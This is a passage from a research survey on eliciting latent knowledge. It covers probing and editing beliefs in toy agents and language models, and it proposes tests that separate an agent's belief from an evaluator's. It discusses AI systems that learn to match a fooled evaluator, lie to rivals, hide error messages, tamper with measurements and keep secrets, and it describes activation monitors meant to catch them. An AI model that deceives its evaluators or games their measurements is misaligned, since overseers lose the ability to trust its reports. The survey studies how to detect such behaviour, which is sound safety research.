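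The researchers tested a direction by copying the activations' position along it from one person's prompt (the source) to another's (the base). If the source person was born in the 1980s and the base person in the 1920s, the model's expected decade of birth should move from the 1920s towards the 1980s. The intervention loss is the squared distance, in decades, between the model's expected decade after the copy and the source person's true decade.

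| Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Typical miss in decades | Angle to Distributed Alignment Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 26.3° |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 0° |

The researchers would have got the ordinary probe's result, 13.7, by doing nothing. The ridge probe largely ignored a direction with 6,700 times the variance of its own, so it did not succeed just by picking the direction that varies most.

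This is direct evidence that a lesson from a toy network can transfer. The toy network showed which probe fails, how and why, and the same thing happened in a model trained on ordinary text. Unlike in the toy network, the standard check would have caught the bad probe in Llama, because the ordinary probe's error on held-out names rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's barely moved (0.27 to 0.28). The likely reason is sampling noise. With only 8,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, much of the covariance that the ordinary probe picked up was accidental and didn't recur on new names.

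The transfer covers only one language model and one kind of fact. The analysis applies to regression on continuous quantities, while most probes of language models are classifiers fitted by logistic regression. Control was partial, since even the best direction missed by two and a half decades. Some of that error may arise because the target was the source's true birth year. If Llama has the wrong decade for the source, a perfect transplant of its belief would still count as an error. Mess3 avoids this problem because the exact posterior determines the target.

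Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, combined the two settings by feeding sequences from hidden Markov models to pretrained language models. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the exact posterior was decodable from the first three layers even when the correct prediction depended on a long stretch of evidence. Replacing all the activations in those layers at the latest position with activations from another sequence did not redirect the prediction, but the same edit in later layers did. Replacing the early copy of the posterior may have made no difference because later layers can still draw on the earlier positions, which the edit leaves unchanged.

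Dai and colleagues intervened on the intermediate results of several candidate algorithms and found the strongest and most consistent effects for a predictor that uses only a short window of recent symbols. They conclude that language models approximate the posterior instead of computing it. The belief the model acts on may therefore differ from the one the probe was trained to find.

A second model, OLMo-2-1B, also had a highly decodable posterior, but every intervention on it failed, even replacing all the activations at a position. This is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the posterior than it seems, because replacing everything in the last layer just reproduces the model's own output for the other sequence. If that output doesn't match the correct prediction either, the model is bad at the task, whether or not it uses the posterior.

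### Agents that act for reward

The Mess3 network predicts symbols rather than acting for reward, and its training objective penalizes inaccurate probabilities at every step. Training for reward puts less pressure on an agent to keep exact probabilities, so these results may not hold for such agents.

Researchers have intervened successfully on reward-trained agents, most thoroughly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed such an agent for its plans. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights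 for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

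The agent solved the level by the longer route in most cases, compared with about 30% of the time after random edits of similar size, so the decoded plans influence what it does.

Editing along probe directions was not always the most effective way to change an agent's actions in Sokoban either. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar agent and found individual channels of its memory that represent future moves. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for editing along probe directions. For box movements, the two methods had similar success rates, at 86.3% and 82.5%.

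But a Sokoban player sees the entire board and every move has a certain result, so there is nothing for the agent to be uncertain about. Other interventions on reward-trained agents also concern something else:

- *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes edits that draw an agent towards one corner of a maze, and *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* an attempt to redirect an agent with probe vectors. Both are about goals.
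- The memory transplant by Wijmans and colleagues moved a blind navigator's entire memory into a second agent that had trained to use it. No one computed what the second agent should then have believed about the house.
- The "belief intervention" in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) adds a description of the true state to the history of a language-model agent. The agent succeeds more often, but this changes its evidence and leaves its activations to adjust by themselves.

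No published experiment appears to have shifted an uncertain belief inside an agent trained only for reward and compared its next action with the correct one. The simulation tests of Mikulik and colleagues come closest. They gave a trained agent a memory state predicted from the exact posterior, but that posterior always matched the agent's actual history. Work on beliefs in language models that recommend flights or navigate grids, such as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), starts from networks that had already learned from text.

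The Tiger problem would suit such an experiment. Kuo and colleagues have already plotted which internal states of their Tiger agents go with listening, opening the left door and opening the right door. An intervention would test whether moving a state changes the action where it should. With one step left, the correct value of each action can be calculated from the rewards and the edited probability. For example, if the edit sets the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.97, opening the right door should be worth +6.7, listening −1 and opening the left door −96.7.

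If the agent estimates a value for each action, the experimenter can compute an intervention loss exactly as in Mess3. If it outputs only an action, the experimenter can check only whether the agent switches from listening to opening when the belief passes 0.9.

Such an edit might change the agent's action without changing its belief, since a direction that represents "open the right-hand door" would also make it open that door. Varying the penalty for meeting the tiger distinguishes these cases. Suppose the agent has trained with a range of announced penalties. Opening is worthwhile when the belief exceeds 0.84 at a penalty of 60, 0.90 at 100, and 0.98 at 500. Setting the belief to 0.85 should therefore make the agent open at a penalty of 60 and listen at 100, and setting it to 0.97 should make it open at 100 and listen at 500. If the agent opens the door at every penalty, the edit has changed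 its decision and not its belief.

The experimenter could also make the edit earlier and let the episode continue. After an edit from 0.5 to 0.85, another growl on the left should raise the agent's belief to 0.97 and make it open the right-hand door, while a growl on the right should return the belief to 0.5 and keep the agent listening. This would test Bayesian updating, which Shai and colleagues did not do. The agent that only counts growls would also pass, because the edit is equivalent to adding one to its lead.

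## Can a toy agent show whether a probe reads the agent's belief or the evaluator's?

The experiments so far involve only the agent's belief, whereas ELK also involves the evaluator's, such as what the SmartVault's owner believes about the diamond. If the evaluator and the agent would agree in every test episode, a probe can match the exact posterior perfectly while reading the evaluator's belief instead of the agent's.

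### Why perfect feedback can still produce a simulator

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what, to analyze the problem. The nodes stand for facts about the environment, the agent's decisions (here, its answers to questions), and the reward. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent observes the fact before it decides. A fact without such an arrow is latent for the agent, so the agent has to infer it. The evaluator also has a node with its own incoming arrows. The agent gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's judgment. In the SmartVault, the footage has an arrow to the evaluator but the diamond's location does not, so the reward can depend on the diamond only through the footage.

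A change in circumstances, such as a jammed wind gauge, replaces the probabilities at one or more nodes. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it would choose the best policy after any such change.

A football referee who relies on linesmen illustrates the difference between honesty and truthfulness. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but wrong, because of his mistaken model of the world rather than bad evidence.

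Honesty and truthfulness coincide if the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under every change must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. Once the model is accurate enough, the agent assigns the true answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct.

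The Tiger problem does not meet the first condition, because growls never settle where the tiger is, so even a perfect reasoner's honest answer can be false. Rewarding true answers would still encourage honesty, since the answer that seems most probable is also the one most likely to earn the reward. But in practice the reward comes from an evaluator, who may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this:

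- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. An agent that aims to match the evaluator then does as well in training as one that aims to give the most probable answer, so a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents could produce either.

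The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't apply to a training method that reliably favors honest agents for some other reason, such as their simplicity or what their internals look like.

The analysis assumes that the agent and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and that the evaluator draws the best conclusion from its evidence. The theorem about capable agents also requires that the best answer varies with the facts and that answering does not change them. Most of these assumptions make ELK easier than it would be in reality, so the impossibility result is more worrying and the result that capable agents are truthful when honest is less reassuring.

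### Labels that fit two answers

These theorems concern training on an agent's behavior, so they do not directly cover a probe, which reads activations. But someone has to supply the probe's labels, and if every label fits both the agent's belief and the evaluator's judgment, the labels give no reason to prefer a probe that reads the belief over one that reads the judgment. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its own probes of language models may capture the overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and objective facts.

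In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a clean case of this ambiguity. A prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is rewarded for telling the truth to allies and lying to rivals. On ally trials the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a "truth probe" fitted on those trials is identical to an "answer probe". On rival trials the bit and the answer are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the rewarded answer must add up to 1. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

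Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted on ally trials then scored 0.006 at predicting the true bit on rival trials, so its predictions were almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information. The second probe was also fitted on about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

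Probes fitted to the ambiguous ally trials do not always track the same thing. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes still followed the truth fairly well, with scores of 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish such probes when the held-out data have the same ambiguity as the data used for fitting.

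A test for ELK needs an agent that draws a conclusion from evidence and an evaluator who draws a different one. In this game, the prompt states the bit, so the model has nothing to infer, and neither quantity is an evaluator's belief.

### A click the evaluator cannot hear

As a constructed example, suppose the Tiger agent listens through a sensor that sometimes fails. When the sensor fails, it reports a growl from a random side, and the agent hears a click. The evaluator receives the same reports but can't hear the clicks, and believes the sensor always works.

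| Reports | Agent should believe "left" | Evaluator believes "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Left with a click | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Left, then left with a click | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Right, then left twice, both with clicks | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The agent should count only the reports without clicks, while the evaluator counts them all. In episodes without clicks, the two counts are always the same, so labels from those episodes match both.

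The second row is enough to test a probe that outputs probabilities, but it can't test an agent that gives one-word answers. At 0.50 the agent considers "left" and "right" equally probable, so either answer is honest. The last row can test such an agent because its honest answer is "right", while the evaluator would answer "left".

If the evaluator instead knew that the sensor fails a tenth of the time, its belief after one left report would be 0.815, slightly below the agent's 0.85. This difference would hardly help show whose belief a probe reads, because without clicks both beliefs depend only on how many more reports one side has than the other, and a flexible probe could convert either belief into the other.

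A reading of 0.85 after a clicked growl might also come from a simple record of the reports rather than from the evaluator's belief. A buzz that both the agent and the evaluator can hear, and that also means the report is random, separates the two explanations. After a left report with a buzz, the evaluator gives the left a probability of 0.50, but a record of reports still favors the left.

The full test has five steps:

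1. Train the agent on the usual door rewards, in episodes that include clicks and buzzes. Then check its actions. With one step left it should open the right-hand door after two ordinary left reports, but listen again if either report came with a click.
2. Freeze the agent's weights and run it through episodes without clicks or buzzes. Fit a probe that predicts the evaluator's belief from the memory state.
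3. Apply the probe, without refitting it, to episodes with clicks and buzzes, and compare its readings with both columns of the table.
4. Repeat step 3 with a harmless chime that the agent has also heard in training and that means nothing. The reading after one left report should stay at 0.85. Otherwise, a probe that drifts to 0.50 whenever it meets an unfamiliar memory state would pass.
5. Fit two more probes on episodes with clicks, one labeled with the agent's posterior and the other with the evaluator's belief. A real evaluator couldn't do this, but it tells the experimenter which of the two beliefs are decodable at all.

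| Reading after "left" with a click | Reading after "left" with a buzz | What the probe probably reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | The agent's belief |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | The evaluator's belief |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | A record of the reports |
| In between | 0.50 | A mixture of the two beliefs |

The check on actions in the first step is essential because an agent that never learned what a click means would have a belief of 0.85 after a clicked growl. A probe that correctly read this belief would appear to be reading the evaluator's.

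### Giving the agent a reason to model the evaluator

The main objection to this test is that it is too easy. An agent rewarded only for opening the right door gains nothing by knowing what the evaluator believes. It needs to remember only which door leads, and by how much, among the reports without clicks. If it stores nothing else, no probe can recover the evaluator's belief, so every method would pass, including those that would fail on a system that models people. Lambrechts and colleagues found that real agents keep some irrelevant information, but here that information would be a trace of old reports, not a model of the evaluator.

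The remedy is to reward the agent for predicting the evaluator's belief. At a random moment in each episode, the agent also has to name the side where the evaluator thinks the tiger is, and it earns a point if it is right. Suppose a fifth of reports come with a click. After one report, an agent that answers with its own best guess would lose about a tenth of these points, because after a click its guess is no better than a coin toss. Training should therefore push the agent to track both its own belief and the evaluator's.

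Rewarding the agent for how an episode looks to the evaluator would be closer to how developers train language models. Lang and colleagues show that when human evaluators see only part of what happens, standard training from their feedback favors policies that look good to them, whether or not the policies are good. But such an agent might learn a fixed habit instead of representing what the evaluator believes. The software assistant in their paper, for example, could learn to always hide error messages without representing its user's beliefs. A fixed habit would work less well if the agent had to predict a belief that changes from one report to the next.

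Some evidence suggests that training on reward can lead agents to model others. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to cook soup with partners who differed in how fast they were at two subtasks. The agents could choose which subtask the partner worked on. They were not directly trained to represent the partner's speeds, but linear probes recovered the speeds from their memory, increasingly well as an episode went on. The probes recovered much less from agents that could not influence their partners, less even than from agents trained with only one partner. This supports both the objection and the remedy. However, a partner's speed usually stays fixed for a whole episode, while an evaluator's belief changes with the evidence, so tracking a belief may be harder to learn.

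Other work studies beliefs more directly, but not in agents that learn from reward. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) trained an observer network to predict the behavior, but not the beliefs, of agents that could hold false beliefs because objects had moved out of their sight. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) probed a video-and-text model and found parts of it from which a linear probe could recover both what a character believes and what an all-seeing observer would believe.

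If the Tiger agent learns to hold both, the test becomes a real one, and simple algebra shows how an ordinary probe can fail it. Let x be the log odds of "left" according to the agent, and y the log odds of "left" that it attributes to the evaluator. Suppose the memory state contains x multiplied by a along one direction, and y multiplied by c along a perpendicular one. A linear probe for the log odds, with weights v and w, reads

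v·a·x + w·c·y

Without clicks, x equals y, so every pair of weights with v·a + w·c = 1 is exactly right. The labels leave infinitely many such pairs. A very small ridge penalty chooses the pair with the smallest sum of squares, and the reading becomes

(a²x + c²y) ÷ (a² + c²)

After one left report with a click, x is 0 and y is 1.73.

| How the agent stores the two beliefs | Probe's reading of "left" |
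|---|---|
| Its own twice as strongly | 0.59 |
| Both equally | 0.70 |
| The evaluator's twice as strongly | 0.80 |

All three probes are perfect on episodes without a click, but none reads the agent's belief correctly after a click. The penalty makes probe fitting select a single answer, whereas Friedl and colleagues assume that training favors none. But it favors the belief that the network stores more strongly, which may not be the agent's.

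Interventions could show which belief a probe reads without any labeled episodes that contain clicks. The agent's choice of door should depend on x, and its prediction of the evaluator should depend on y. If an edit along a candidate direction changes the choice of door but not the prediction, the direction carries the agent's own belief. The method is easy to apply to this toy agent because the agent has a separate output for each belief, which a larger system may not have.

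Jayabahu's game appears to be the closest published experiment to this test. It uses models trained on reward and scores probes against two rival quantities, but it has no evaluator with a belief and no posterior to compute. For larger environments, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a reinforcement-learning platform in which agents can tamper with the process that produces their feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent's beliefs cannot contain facts that its history does not reveal, so the agent would still need evidence that the evaluator lacks. An agent has such evidence if it watches a diamond through an accurate camera before tampering with that camera.

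### Two designs for language models

Researchers have built related tests for language models, where they can control what a model says but cannot compute what it should believe. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models.

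They fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts the model outputs the correct answer, so the labels fit both the correct answer and the model's output. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions mostly matched the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, the predictions sometimes matched the model's output instead.

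In the hardest version, probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's mistaken answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. A separate detector, which flagged prompts with unusual patterns of probe outputs, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

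These results are encouraging, but the design is open to the same objection as the lone Tiger agent. A quirky model has to work out Bob's answer only when Bob's name appears. On the prompts used to fit the probe, it does not need to represent what Bob would say, so a probe is unlikely to pick up Bob's judgment there. Mallen and colleagues also score the probes against the correct answer, which is not always what the model believes.

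*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) avoids the first problem by training models to predict the evaluator's evidence. Each example comes with several measurements of whether something happened. In a trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. In an untrusted set, tampering may have made them all positive. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones without labels for the untrusted set. Roger and colleagues note that because the model learns to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, its activations must contain a direction for that prediction, though they may not contain one for the truth.

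One dataset uses the diamond example from the original ELK report. Its short Python programs put a diamond in a vault, let a protector and a robber act, and then measure the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. A robber can take the diamond and leave a rock that is just as hard. The training data include 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which a tenth are fake successes.

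| Dataset | What the method must determine | AUROC for predicting whether all measurements are positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | 0.93 | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI system in a story really makes its profit target | 0.91 | Probing for signs of tampering did best but was far from perfect |
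| Text properties | Whether a text meets a stated condition | 0.75 | Probing for signs of tampering beat simple baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | 0.80 | Simple baselines did better than the probing techniques |

On the stories, probes fitted only on trusted examples scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The click is meant to expose a similar failure, but in the stories the model does have to represent the evidence that fools the evaluator.

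The technique that did best on the stories learns to recognize examples where some measurements are positive and others negative, on the theory that something like tampering has happened there. It then looks for the same signs where all the measurements agree. An experimenter could try it in the Tiger problem by giving the evaluator two sensors that fail separately. When they disagree, the evaluator knows that at least one report is wrong, even without hearing a click. But a working sensor is also wrong 15% of the time, so two working sensors would disagree in about a quarter of cases (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), and a probe trained on disagreement could learn to detect these ordinary errors instead of broken sensors. The experimenter knows exactly when each sensor failed, and so could check which of the two the probe had learned to detect.

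## Can beliefs be read without labels, in words or from behaviour?

A probe fitted to an evaluator's labels can reproduce the evaluator's mistakes. Some methods need no labels for the fact in question. They look for activations that obey the laws of probability, train a language model to describe activations in words, or compare an agent's reports with its actions. The experiments below all used language models. The Tiger versions are constructed examples that show how each method would be scored against a known posterior.

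### Logic in place of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) for yes-or-no questions. They give a language model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for both versions. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the two versions are true, they should add up to 1. A linear probe learns to output these probabilities by minimizing the average of

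(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term enforces consistency, but a probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term rewards confidence. Before fitting the probe, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for bias towards one option) and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS also stayed accurate when one model's answers got worse, which was promising for ELK. When the researchers first showed that model a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%.

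A Tiger agent doesn't take yes-or-no questions, but the problem is symmetric, so each history can be similarly paired with its mirror image, in which every growl comes from the other side. If the probability that the tiger is on the left is b after the original history, it is 1 − b after the mirror image. An experimenter could run the agent through both histories in each pair, record the memory states and fit a probe with the same loss. For "left, left, right" and its mirror image, four possible readings would score as follows.

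| Reading | "Left" after left, left, right | "Left" after right, right, left | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| The side that is ahead, with certainty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The latest growl, with certainty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The exact posterior has a loss of 0.15² because it is uncertain, while the latest growl has a loss of zero even though it points to the less likely side. Over all histories of three growls, the exact posterior has an average loss of 0.0086. The latest growl and the side with more growls both have a loss of zero, so the loss can't distinguish them, although the latest growl is right 85% of the time and the side with more growls 94%.

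The confidence term in CCS causes the trouble. Its justification is that every statement is either true or false. That holds for the environment state, but a reasoner with limited evidence should often be unsure. After "left, right", the correct reading of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25, the highest any consistent probe can receive. CCS is better suited to questions the model can answer with near certainty, such as whether cats are mammals, than to a POMDP designed to create uncertainty.

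Dropping the confidence term wouldn't help. Suppose the agent stores its growls as a list of +1s and −1s, so that the mirrored history reverses every sign. A linear probe with no constant term computes a weighted sum z of the list and outputs σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, which converts log odds to a probability. For the mirrored history it outputs σ(−z), which equals 1 − σ(z). Every choice of weights therefore satisfies the consistency term perfectly, so that term can't identify the right weights.

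With the confidence term restored, larger weights almost always reduce the loss, whatever the probe is reading. Bayes' rule requires equal weights on the growls, but the loss penalises them because the two sides then tie about a quarter of the time after two growls. Each tie has a loss of 0.25 however large the weights are, and a probe that ignores the first growl avoids ties entirely.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. The probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, with the reverse for the "No" version, which makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof shows that such a probe is optimal, but not that training will find it or that a linear probe can express it. Both depend on which features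 are prominent in the activations, so the researchers also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS probes of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave her answer for companies, although all the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights.

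Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion itself. When the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have detected whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word in her opinion. They also call for testbeds for ELK methods. In a small POMDP, an experimenter could compute each quantity a probe might track (the agent's posterior, another observer's posterior or the latest growl) after every history and see which one the probe's readings follow.

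Earlier in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found the truth. A person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods that add more consistency rules to have the same problem, because a capable model can simulate many people's beliefs.

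The Tiger agent with the failing sensor shows how bad this could be for ELK. After a left report with a click, the agent should assign probability 0.50 to the tiger being on the left, while the evaluator, who can't hear the click, assigns 0.85. Both beliefs are perfectly consistent under mirroring. The loss is 0.25 for the agent's belief and only 0.0225 for the evaluator's, so minimising it favours the evaluator's belief, which is more confident only because it doesn't take the click into account.

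Attempts to fix CCS have focused on distracting features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the usual normalization removes only the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge either. It proposes grouping similar activations and normalizing within each group. This makes sense for "Banana" and "Shed", which have nothing to do with the review. But in the Tiger problem, the distracting feature is the latest growl, which is also evidence, so a normalization that removed everything in the memory state that varies with it would also remove part of the agent's belief.

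### Descriptions in words

A language model can also learn to answer questions about activations in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert activations from a target model into the input of another copy of the same model, which they have trained for this purpose. The input contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. After the second layer, they add the target's activation v to the oracle's activation h at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

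h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

The training data had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activations. These tasks have known answers, but the hope is that the oracle will then answer questions that nobody has labels for.

The researchers tested this on models that other teams had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%. The oracles also often gave wrong answers. They weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they usually answered even when their confidence was low.

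In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucination and vagueness in the oracles' answers. They used new training data, activations from several layers and a stronger insertion of those activations, which raised the average score on their test suite from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The oracles still hallucinated often. Asking the same question several times and keeping only consistent answers is a partial remedy. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but four in five questions went unanswered.

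A known posterior would expose both faults. The simplest set-up is a language model that plays the Tiger problem in text, since an oracle can't read the memory of a small recurrent network without extra training. The experimenter trains the oracle on other questions and then asks how likely the tiger is to be on the left. Suppose the history is "left, left, right", and the oracle answers that the agent has heard conflicting growls and now leans towards the right. The answer is fluent and correct about the growls, but the posterior for "left" is 0.85. If the oracle answers only that the agent is trying to work out where the tiger is, the experimenter can check whether its answers change with the posterior, since an answer that is the same after every history gives no information about the agent's belief.

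The comparison works best with numbers. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery, one of them had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but an AUROC of 0.83 when they used the relative strength of "Yes" and "No" instead of the final answer. In the Tiger problem, such a bias might appear as a roughly constant gap between the oracle's log odds and the correct ones, which an experimenter could measure and subtract.

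An oracle can still get the right probability by reconstructing the text that the target model has read and answering from that, without using anything the target has concluded. Researchers call this "text inversion". It is the readout fallacy again, but with a probe that can reason. The secret-word task guards against it by using a secret that appears nowhere in the text. Bauer and colleagues built their training questions from the model's written reasoning. They split the reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations.

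An agent whose belief is wrong in a known way allows a sharper test of whether an oracle reads that belief. The earlier agent, for example, treats growls as 95% reliable when they are 85% reliable. After one growl on the left, an oracle that reconstructs the history and applies the true rules gives 0.85, while one that reads the agent's belief gives 0.95. Scoring against the correct posterior would favor the first oracle, but the agent opens a door too early, which supports the second.

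Agreement between samples wouldn't settle the matter, since an oracle that always reconstructs the history would agree with itself every time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need question-and-answer data. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions tend to get the theme of a text right but can get details wrong. For example, the description for a text about a historical dynasty may include a king whom the text doesn't mention.

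Reading beliefs often depends on recovering a specific detail, such as the treasure's side in the T-Maze. If the side accounted for a tenth of the variance in the agent's memory, a description that omitted it could still reconstruct the other 90%, more than these systems achieve. The two models could also develop a private code. If the first always wrote "left" when the tiger was on the right, and the second learned to interpret it that way, the reconstruction could be perfect and every description wrong. To make this less likely, the researchers start both models from copies of the target, train them first on ordinary summaries, and penalize the first model for drifting too far. Where the correct posterior is known, comparing the descriptions with it would reveal a reversed code after a single growl.

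Another way to check a description is to edit it. When a model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which is evidence that the description captured something the model used. But they could not compare readings about whether a model suspected it was being tested with the truth, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs. They could only check that the readings rose and fell with how artificial the situation looked.

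Other methods of reading activations produce single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the Jacobian lens that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens uses a linear map at each layer to list the concepts that the model's activations represent. Such a list is a rather coarse account of a belief, because it might include "left" both after one growl, when the posterior is 0.85, and after three, when it is 0.99.

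Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss more problems.

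### What actions reveal about a stated belief

If an agent can state a probability, its choices offer a check that needs no access to its activations. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* gives an exact condition for the stated probability to be the one the agent acts on:

P(outcome | stated belief, action) = P(outcome | stated belief)

Given the stated belief, the agent's action should provide no further information about the outcome. This condition holds for any agent whose choices depend on the case only through its belief, because if it has the same belief in two cases, it has the same chance of choosing each action, even if the truth differs between them. The agent may choose partly at random and may have any goals, as long as the value of an action depends only on the action and the true state.

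Suppose a Tiger agent states a 0.9 probability that the tiger is on the left whenever it has heard one or two more growls from the left than from the right. With one step remaining, it listens if the difference is one and opens the right-hand door if it is two. When the agent states 0.9 at this step, the tiger is on the left 85% of the time if the agent listens and 97% of the time if it opens the door. Its action gives information about the tiger's location that its statement omits, so it fails the test. The agent may not intend to mislead anyone, since rounding is enough to cause this failure.

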